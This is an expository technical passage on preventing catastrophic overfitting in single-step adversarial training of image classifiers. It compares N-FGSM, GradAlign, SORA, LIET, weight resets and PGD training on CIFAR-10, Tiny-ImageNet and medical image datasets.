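Penalties on misaligned gradients, on abnormal examples and on class-wise perturbations have each prevented the collapse in some experiments, though each is based on a different explanation of it. Any of them might work by keeping the loss close to linear, whatever makes it nonlinear, so their success does not show which explanation is correct.

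## Preventing the collapse

Researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by changing the attack's starting point, its step size, the training loss, or the network's weights. A useful remedy must keep the network robust to the end of training without using up the computation that a single-step attack saves. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

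### Noise inside the budget

The 2020 recipe starts from random uniform noise η within the budget, takes a sign step of size α and clips the total change to ε, without extra passes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, and a calculation on a single component gives how much shorter they are.

Suppose the gradient's sign is positive for that component. Before clipping, its total change is uniform between α − ε and α + ε, and clipping returns everything above ε to ε. For α between 0 and 2ε, the expected squared change is

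(1/2ε) · [ ∫ u² du (from α − ε to ε) + α·ε² ] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

The integral covers the outcomes within the budget, and the term α·ε² covers those that clipping moves to ε. A negative sign gives the same result by symmetry, so for all d components

E‖δ‖₂² = d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

The square root of this rises steadily with α. With no gradient step, it is √d·ε/√3, the length of the noise alone. At α = 2ε, clipping sends every component to ±ε, and the length is √d·ε, the same as for FGSM. The recommended step of 1.25ε gives a squared length of (101/128)·dε² and a length of about 0.89·√d·ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the length is about 1.54, compared with 1.74 for FGSM. A plain sign step of about 7.1/255 has the same length.

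These values are root-mean-square lengths, which are slightly larger than the expected lengths, but the difference is negligible in 3,072 dimensions. The calculation also assumes that the noise in a component does not affect the gradient's sign there, which is true for a linear loss but only approximately true for a curved one. Clipping ensures that the perturbation is never longer than √d·ε, even if that assumption fails.

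A shorter perturbation reduces the error term (L/2)‖δ‖₂² of the smoothness bound, here by 21%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested whether Euclidean length also matters in ReLU networks by setting some components of each perturbation to zero and leaving the rest at ±8/255. The linear approximation became more accurate as the length fell, even though the ℓ∞ size stayed the same.

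Shorter perturbations do not seem to explain the whole benefit of a random start, though. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, so it failed by 7/255. If only length mattered, training with a random start should fail by about 7.9/255, where its perturbations are as long as FGSM's at 7/255. It did not fail until 10/255.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the random start had already failed at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, the earlier random-start run collapsed and the plain FGSM run did not. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found the reverse at the same setting, with 16.5% robust accuracy for the random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. A single run near the limit is therefore weak evidence that a setting is safe.

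### Noise beyond the budget

De Jorge and colleagues argue that noise and attack compete for space when both have to fit inside the budget, because clipping removes part of the gradient step. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation. It attacks the noisy image and does not clip the result to ε:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇J(x + η)), with each component of η uniform between −k and k.

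The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε, so a single component can move by up to 3ε, or 24/255 at the usual budget of ε = 8/255. Training still takes two passes per batch.

The expected squared length is easier to compute without clipping. The noise averages to zero, so the cross term between noise and step disappears (again assuming that the noise does not affect the sign), and

E‖δ‖₂² = d · (k²/3 + α²) = (7/3)·dε² for the default values.

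This gives a length of 1.53·√d·ε, or 2.66 on a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, about 1.7 times the length with a clipped random start. Even so, N-FGSM training did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 27.7%. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 46.1% for the random start, but its clean accuracy was 80.6%, 3.5 points lower than with the random start.

Short perturbations therefore cannot be necessary for avoiding the collapse. A run with less noise, using k = 0.5ε and α = ε, is stronger evidence. The squared length is 1.08·dε², slightly more than that of plain FGSM, yet robust accuracy was 47.9% instead of 0%. Length measured from the noisy image doesn't explain the difference either, because the sign step from there is exactly as long as in plain FGSM.

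The size of the noise relative to the step seems to matter more. At 8/255, a step of 1.25ε caused a collapse with noise of size k = 0.5ε but gave 49.7% with k = ε. With k still at ε, increasing the step to 1.5ε brought the collapse back. Longer steps without noise always failed, so larger training perturbations do not help by themselves. Noise without a gradient step gave robustness only at small budgets.

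De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss. In their plots, the loss around an image stayed nearly linear after N-FGSM training but was badly distorted after plain FGSM training. This would also explain why a shorter step works, since a nearly linear loss and a short step both keep the gradient accurate to the end of the step.

The defaults do not work everywhere. On SVHN at 12/255, the ResNet-18 needed k = 3ε. A wide residual network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a smaller step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.1%, only 0.6 points more than the random start. That run used a step of 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule found by accident during debugging. The schedule did not help the other methods.

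A more serious failure occurred on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack after N-FGSM training. They searched for better settings for the existing methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without greatly reducing accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Penalties on a curved loss

Noise may smooth the loss indirectly, but a penalty can do so explicitly. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, adds gradient alignment to the training objective:

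J(x + δ) + λ · [1 − cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + η))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation and η is a random point within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two input gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

Lowering the penalty means differentiating input gradients with respect to the weights, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues compared the main options on the same network, averaging three runs for each. The cost for GradAlign is its running time converted into passes:

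| Training | Passes per batch | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 6 | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

GradAlign is about as robust as N-FGSM but takes three times the computation. PGD-2 is better and faster than GradAlign at 8/255 and 12/255, and worse only at 16/255, where some of its runs collapsed.

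GradAlign prevents the collapse over a wide range of perturbation budgets. Training remained stable for 200 epochs at 8/255, and for budgets up to 32/255, although clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23%. Simpler penalties were less reliable at 16/255. A penalty on the gradient's squared length gave 13.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 11 points, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave 25.4%, compared with 28.9% for GradAlign. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the difference to GradAlign's use of only the gradient's direction.

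The weight λ needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, while on SVHN it was 2.5 at 8/255. Both CIFAR-10 values were chosen using test accuracy, which could inflate the results, but probably not by much, because any λ between 0.25 and 4 worked nearly as well at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for a wide residual network on SVHN at 6/255 and above. Some or all runs at each setting ended close to a classifier that gives every image the same label.

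ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, tests linearity without second derivatives. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a point c = (1 − t)·a + t·b between them, and penalises

[J(c) − (1 − t)·J(a) − t·J(b)]².

The penalty is zero when the loss is linear. Computing it requires evaluating the loss at three extra points and backpropagating through them. The evidence for ELLE is mixed. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, it was among the few earlier methods that stayed robust on the medical datasets, though it used much more computation or memory than other fast methods. But in the benchmark results that Pan reprints, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some runs must have collapsed.

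Lin's penalty on abnormal adversarial examples grows with their share of the batch and with how much the attack changes the network's outputs on them. It requires an extra forward pass. The penalty prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments, but a version combined with N-FGSM's noise did not improve on N-FGSM in the benchmark. The combined version's AutoAttack accuracy was 47.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.8% for N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, compared with 18.8% for N-FGSM. The penalty takes effect only after the attack has lowered the loss on some examples, which may be too late on harder data.

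### Starting points from earlier perturbations

A random starting point ignores what earlier attacks have found. FGSM-PGI, a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues, starts the attack from a perturbation δ₀ taken from earlier in training. It then takes a sign step from x + δ₀ to reach a new perturbation δ, and adds a penalty that keeps the network's logits z similar at the two points:

J(x + δ) + λ · ‖z(x + δ) − z(x + δ₀)‖₂²

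The attack's forward pass already computes the logits at x + δ₀, so the method needs little extra computation. Memory can be a larger problem. Storing one perturbation per training image as 32-bit numbers takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 but about 770 gigabytes for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, about two points more than N-FGSM. The penalty could encourage gradient masking, because it flattens the loss along the direction the attack uses. Pan warns that comparing logits at the attack's starting point creates a feedback loop and destroys robustness. However, one of Pan's runs with this arrangement scored 49.85% under AutoAttack, so the danger must depend on other settings.

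LIET, which Pan published with other colleagues in 2025, aims to remove information about the label from the perturbation, so that the network cannot exploit it as in label leaking. On CIFAR-10, LIET's accuracy was 56.0% under PGD-50 and 50.0% under AutoAttack, where it almost matched FGSM-PGI. Pan's guarded method dropped by only about four points between the two attacks, compared with six for LIET, and ranked below LIET under PGD-50 but above it under AutoAttack.

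### A norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The sign function gives the smallest non-zero gradient component the same step as the largest. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) replaces the sign function with the ℓp step from the dual-norm derivation, for values of p between 2 and infinity. Each component's step size is then proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This method uses the same two passes as FGSM and adds no noise. With p = 32, a component a thousand times smaller than the largest still moves 80% as far, and with p = 16 it moves 63% as far.

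In their runs at 8/255 with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, setting p to 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not reliably prevent it. Low values prevented it but gave less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The best range on CIFAR-10 was about 16 to 32. Results on CIFAR-100 were more sensitive to the choice of p, while training on SVHN tolerated higher values. A fixed p therefore needs tuning for each dataset.

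Mehouachi and Jabari trace the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few components. The cosine between g and a sign step with no zero components is ‖g‖₁/(√d·‖g‖₂), which is 1 if all components of g have the same magnitude and falls towards 1/√d as one component dominates. So a concentrated gradient points in a very different direction from the sign step. Their adaptive version lowers p when the gradient is concentrated and raises it otherwise. They report better results than earlier fast methods on standard benchmarks.

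Changing the norm also changes the length of the step, which makes this explanation hard to test. An ℓp step of size ε has a Euclidean length of at most d^(1/2 − 1/p)·ε. On a CIFAR-10 image, this is 78% of the FGSM length for p = 32 and 61% for p = 16. At ε = 8/255, these lengths are equivalent to sign steps of 6.2/255 and 4.8/255. Plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 is stable up to 6/255, so shorter steps alone might account for much of the benefit. The observation that motivated the method has the same problem, because it came from comparing ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with ℓ2 training at 32/255, whose perturbations are about 14 times shorter. A sign step shortened to the same Euclidean length would be a better control.

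ZeroGrad, an earlier method, leaves the pixels with the smallest gradient components unchanged. It also needs only two passes, and it prevented a complete collapse in de Jorge and colleagues' tests. However, its robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 13.1%, less than half that of N-FGSM.

### Step sizes that follow the curvature

If the loss rises and then falls along the attack direction, a shorter step can reach a higher loss than the full step. Kim, Lee and Lee therefore evaluate the network at several points along the perturbation. Their method takes about three passes per batch, and de Jorge and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at only 33.0% for perturbations of 8/255 and 1.9% for 16/255.

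Teymourian and colleagues estimate the best step from gradients that training already computes. Their method, SORA, approximates the loss along the sign direction s = sign(g) by a quadratic:

J(x + αs) ≈ J(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)·sᵀHs

A step of size α₀ changes the slope from ‖g‖₁ to r‖g‖₁, where r is the slope ratio that also serves to diagnose lost linearity. If r is below 1, the quadratic reaches its maximum where the slope is zero, at

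α* = α₀ / (1 − r).

For example, if a step of 0.02 halves the slope, the loss should peak at a step of 0.04. SORA replaces r with a running average v over batches and applies the result to the next batch:

v ← 0.95·v + 0.05·r

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)) if v is below 1, and 2ε otherwise.

The perturbation starts as uniform noise between −ε and ε, and each component then gets its own random step size between 0 and α*. The algorithm clips only to the valid pixel range. Like PertAlign, it adds negligible computation.

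The rule is a heuristic based on the quadratic, because the constant 0.02 is a fixed setting rather than the step that produced the measured r. At ε = 8/255, the upper limit of 2ε applies until v falls below 0.68. On CIFAR-10, v hardly ever fell that low after the first few batches, so the adaptive rule had almost no effect there. At that limit the expected squared length is (1/3 + 4/3)·dε² = (5/3)·dε², so SORA is another method that avoids the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's.

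On PathMNIST, by contrast, the step size changed throughout training. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on all six of their datasets and compared it with other methods at their best published settings. At 8/255, AutoAttack gave:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
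| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the main gain was in clean accuracy. On PathMNIST, every method except SORA lost almost all of its robustness.

On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step for each component reduced it only to 45.4%. Teymourian and colleagues emphasise varied perturbations as a defence against epsilon overfitting, but in this experiment most of the improvement came from the adaptive step size. The gap of about ten points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST is larger than usual, so PGD-10 is a poor guide to robustness on that dataset.

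SORA did not collapse in any of its developers' tests, but Pan's comparison does not include it. SORA also uses the same step size for all images, which could still be wrong for an image where the loss curves unusually fast.

### Early stopping and a reset to averaged weights

Early stopping monitors PGD accuracy during training and keeps the best weights from before the collapse. The attack stays the same, and the only overhead is the monitoring.

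The saved network is often mediocre because its training was cut short. At 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* also found that early stopping often greatly reduced clean accuracy. If PGD-10 fails to detect a collapse, early stopping can select the collapsed network.

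Pan's method continues training instead. Because the running average of the weights, w̄, can stay robust while the current weights w collapse, the method copies the average back into the network. At the end of each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images and applies this rule:

```
if best_accuracy_so_far − current_accuracy > 8 points
   and at least 3 epochs have passed since the last reset
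   and there have been fewer than 5 resets:
       w = w_average
```

Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so random variation alone should rarely trigger a reset.

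A delay of one epoch can make the rescue fail. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, the one with a threshold of 8 points reached a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while the one with a threshold of 10 did not flag the first abnormal epoch and ended at 7.9%. Post-collapse weights make up as much as 17% of the average after one epoch and 32% after two.

The reset itself needs no extra passes if training already includes the validation check, but it depends on a training method that takes more compute. Pan trains on the clean cross-entropy loss plus two penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial logits. One is the squared difference for each image, and the other is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the differences across the batch. Each step takes three forward computations. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best two-pass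 methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, all four finished between 50.2% and 50.6%, but the reset rescued only one of them. The other three never triggered it. Small changes to the code alter the random numbers, which changes which runs collapse. (Pan reports three resets for the rescued run in the text and four in a table.) A control that reset the same run at epoch 18, without any detection, reached 50.0%, which is good evidence that the averaged weights made the rescue possible.

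Four runs without a collapse are too few to establish reliability. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The final runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet never triggered a reset, so their good results come from the training method and do not test the rescue.

The reset failed with plain FGSM training, where the average loses robustness along with the weights. AutoAttack accuracy was 38.3%, about the same as the 37.3% in the benchmark without resets. When Pan removed the limits on resets, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs and the result was slightly worse. Pulling the weights continuously towards the average was no safer. With the coupled training method, a weak pull failed in one run out of five, and a stronger pull ruined the only run that used it.

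### An order for trying them

It makes sense to start with changes that add no forward or backward passes and need few settings, and to move to compute-heavy or less tested methods only when measurements show they are needed.

1. Save checkpoints and measure held-out PGD-10 accuracy from the first epoch. Most of the remedies have failed on some dataset or budget, and early stopping then at least preserves a usable network.
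2. Train with N-FGSM at k = 2ε and α = ε. It changes only a few lines of code, adds no passes, and has worked over a wider range of budgets than the clipped random start.
3. If robustness collapses, increase the noise to 3ε or 4ε, or shorten the step. These are the changes that worked for de Jorge and colleagues, and they are simpler to test than a new norm.
4. If that also fails, try SORA. It still takes two passes, and on PathMNIST it succeeded where N-FGSM failed. For data very different from ordinary photographs, it is reasonable to try it first.
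5. Once training is stable, try FGSM-PGI or LIET for higher robust accuracy. They come later because they add more settings and, in the case of FGSM-PGI, possibly a large memory cost.
6. Use GradAlign only if the cheaper methods fail, and compare it with PGD-2, which takes about half the computation.
7. Add the weight reset only if the averaged weights stay robust when the current ones collapse. Testing this requires recomputing the batch normalisation statistics for the averaged network first, because with outdated statistics Pan's averaged networks performed no better than chance.

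## Choosing between one step and several

A developer who trains on PGD examples can avoid most of these remedies, but training then takes extra passes through the network. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much robustness single-step training loses, how much time it saves and how often its runs fail. These are hard to judge from the papers that introduce new methods, because their networks, schedules and training data differ. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark to compare the methods under one protocol.

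They reimplemented 21 training methods in a single codebase and ran each with three random seeds. The network was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and with no images from outside the dataset. After each epoch, the code measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), and the final test used the weights with the best score. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

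| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
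| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start method designed to converge more smoothly, was the fastest of the 21 methods and more robust than N-FGSM. LIET came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long.

### The fair PGD comparison

These results include PGD training with and without weight averaging. Only the version with averaging is a fair comparison, because Pan and Yao also used a running average of the weights for the single-step methods. Averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and took about 1% more time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, even N-FGSM scores more than three points higher than PGD training without averaging (44.33%), but it scores 2.7 points lower than PGD training with averaging.

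Which method scores higher also depends on the attack used to test it. LIET beats PGD training with averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but falls behind under AutoAttack, which lowers LIET's score much more than the PGD-trained network's.

### Collapsed runs behind healthy averages

Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% in the benchmark but 0% in Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, under the same attack and budget. Pan found that it also collapses early under the benchmark's protocol, but there the averaged weights stay robust after the collapse, and the selection rule keeps the best epoch. The small standard deviation of 0.30 therefore shows only that averaging and selection consistently compensate for the collapse.

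At least 11 of the benchmark's 63 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, yet no method's average AutoAttack accuracy is below 32%.

The results for the random start suggest a similar rescue in one of its three runs. If the other two runs scored the same, the mean and standard deviation imply that each reached about 46% and the third about 37%, the same as plain FGSM training. PGD-10 accuracy splits the same way, into 52% and 43%, and plain FGSM training again matches the lower value.

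Selection by PGD-10 can also miss a collapse, which probably happened with ELLE, the linearity penalty. The same calculation gives about 47% for two of its runs and 3% for the third. That third run would have had about 47% accuracy under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so the selection rule would not have rejected it. Its clean accuracy was probably about 88%, compared with 73% for the other two. These figures are reconstructed from summary statistics, but anyone who repeats the benchmark can check them by running AutoAttack on each seed separately.

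### Why PGD took only 3.5 times as long

PGD training with averaging took 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM training, although PGD-10 training needs 5.5 times as many passes. Pan and Yao do not say how many steps their training attack takes. If it takes seven, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD training needs only 4 times as many passes as FGSM training, which is much closer to the measured 3.5.

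Attack passes may also take less time than training passes. An attack needs only the input gradient, so the code can skip the weight gradients, which account for roughly a third of the computation in a full pass. Skipping them would reduce the ratio expected from the pass count to 3.4 for seven steps and 4.6 for ten. The PGD-10 validation adds the same time to every run, which lowers the ratio further. A fixed start-up time cannot be the main cause, because the ratio was also 3.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, where runs took four times as long.

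Seven steps is the simplest explanation, but the timings are too imprecise to confirm it. The random start does slightly more work than plain FGSM yet finished 94 seconds sooner, so the timings are accurate to within several per cent at best. For planning, the measured times are still more useful than the pass counts. On CIFAR-10, FGSM took 33 minutes, LIET took 43 and PGD took just under two hours.

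### Results on harder datasets

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and four times as many pixels per image.

| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 |
| FGSM with a random start | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
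| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 |
| NuAT | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |

LIET leads PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet by 0.11 points, about one standard error of the difference, so the two are tied. GradAlign is hard to justify on that dataset, because it took longer than PGD training and was less robust than N-FGSM.

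Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets, but several methods are exceptions. NuAT, which penalises the nuclear norm of the change in logits, was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. GAT, which uses guided adversarial examples to smooth the loss, fell from 49.15% on CIFAR-10 to 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet, where it also did worse than plain FGSM.

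NuAT may have failed because of its settings. Pan later added a nuclear-norm penalty to the method with weight resets. A penalty weight of 4.0, which worked on CIFAR-10, gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Reducing it to 1.25 and strengthening the method's other penalty gave 27.15%, slightly better than PGD training with averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a penalty weight of 1.0 gave 20.47%, 0.7 points above PGD training. These leads may be somewhat optimistic, because Pan found the penalty weights with small sweeps and reports AutoAttack accuracy for the settings tried. If that score guided the choice, the test images influenced it. The benchmark is also limited because giving every method the same schedule does not ensure that all are equally well tuned.

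The methods differ more in clean accuracy than in accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, LIET scores 0.26 points lower than PGD training with averaging under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 7.2 points lower (50.5% compared with 57.6%). FGSM-PGI, which starts from earlier perturbations, has 56.6% clean accuracy and 26.3% under AutoAttack, so many users would prefer it. But on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 gigabytes of GPU memory, about four times as much as LIET.

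### Who ran the comparison

Pan and Yao helped develop four of the methods they compare: LIET and three versions of FGSM that start from universal perturbations, which work on many images. These are four of the six most robust single-step methods in their CIFAR-10 results. They also helped develop one of the benchmark's attacks and wrote the code for the competing methods. Their published code and settings make the comparison easier to check, and methods from other groups also score well, but developers usually know best how to tune their own methods.

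Teymourian and colleagues, a separate group, measured 43.95% for N-FGSM and 46.15% for PGD-10 training with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The 2.2-point gap is close to the benchmark's 2.7. They did not test LIET, so they cannot confirm its near tie with PGD training.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

Their experiments are also the best recent evidence on whether the comparison holds beyond small residual networks. They include WideResNet-28-10, which has ten times the usual number of channels per layer, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, except for TissueMNIST (greyscale images of kidney cells), where the budget was 3/255.

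| Data and network | Random start | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 42.48% | 43.95% | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 45.26% | 44.96% | 42.69% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 23.74% | 23.77% | 22.29% | 25.20% |
| TissueMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.12% | 48.15% | 47.06% | 46.75% | 48.56% |
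| PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | 1.03% | 1.90% | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |
| PathMNIST, ViT-Small | 7.24% | 7.47% | 25.74% | 43.09% | not reported |

The type of data mattered much more than the size of the network. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start failed on the wider network, but the gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 training did not grow. On PathMNIST, the best single-step method in the table was 15 points behind PGD-10 training, and PGD-2 beat that method with only one more pass per batch.

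Plain FGSM training can fail even at a small budget, and a budget that is safe on one dataset may be unsafe on another. Training was stable on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, but on TissueMNIST it ended with 0.04% accuracy at 3/255.

Teymourian and colleagues suggest that vision transformers are less prone to collapse. On CIFAR-10, a ViT trained with plain FGSM did avoid it and reached 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.2% for PGD-2 training. But the FGSM-trained network classified only 38% of clean images correctly, so this is weak evidence about transformers accurate enough to use. On PathMNIST, the FGSM-trained ViT did collapse, with 82.4% accuracy under FGSM and 8.2% under PGD-10, the usual sign of catastrophic overfitting.

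Multi-step training can also fail. A ResNet-18 trained on PathMNIST with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between clean and adversarial predictions, scored 18.64% both on clean images and under every attack. A network that gives every image the same label would produce this pattern.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare single-step and PGD training on the full ImageNet, or on large vision transformers like those now in practical use. Teymourian and colleagues used the 100-class subset, with one run per method, and said they lacked the computing power to train transformers on ImageNet. In older ImageNet runs, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM training only with "free" training.

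There is also little recent evidence on budgets above 8/255. The benchmark tests only 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues' 2026 accuracy at 16/255 was measured under PGD-10, which can overstate robustness. The most useful figures are still those of de Jorge and colleagues from 2022. In their results, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was lower than that of PGD-10 training by 6% in relative terms at 8/255 and by 14% at 16/255.

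### When to use each

For a final model on a small dataset, PGD training with weight averaging is the better default. On CIFAR-10 it takes about 74 minutes longer than LIET, but the model is slightly more robust and more accurate on clean images, and training is much less likely to collapse. Teymourian and colleagues, who developed a single-step method, also say that multi-step training may suit users when computation is not a major concern.

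Single-step training makes more sense when someone needs many runs or each run is long. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET matched the robustness of PGD training in 3.2 hours instead of 7.9. N-FGSM took 2.3 hours and was one point less robust, so it is a reasonable choice for early experiments on ordinary photographs at budgets up to 8/255. On a larger network, N-FGSM is also much safer than the clipped random start.

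Tuning a single-step method can take up the time it saves over a multi-step one. On CIFAR-10, three LIET runs take longer than one PGD run, so a single-step method is no longer faster if its settings must be tuned again for each new dataset. It remains faster if its settings are fixed or have already been tested on similar data.

If the developer notices every collapse and repeats the run, LIET's average training time on CIFAR-10 stays below PGD's until about 63% of runs fail. However, PGD-10 validation alone is not enough to detect collapse reliably. PGD training is the better choice for someone who can't run AutoAttack on the finished network or can't repeat a long run that fails near the end.

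For unfamiliar data such as medical images, it is best to train one PGD-10 model first, even if the plan is to use a single-step method later. On PathMNIST, PGD-10 training reaches 50.7% and SORA reaches 35.5%, so a developer who ran only SORA could mistake its result for the limit of what the data allows. If PGD-10 takes too long, PGD-2 works better on such data than any single-step method in the table. PGD-10 is also the safer choice for perturbation budgets well above 8/255, where PGD-2 runs have collapsed too.
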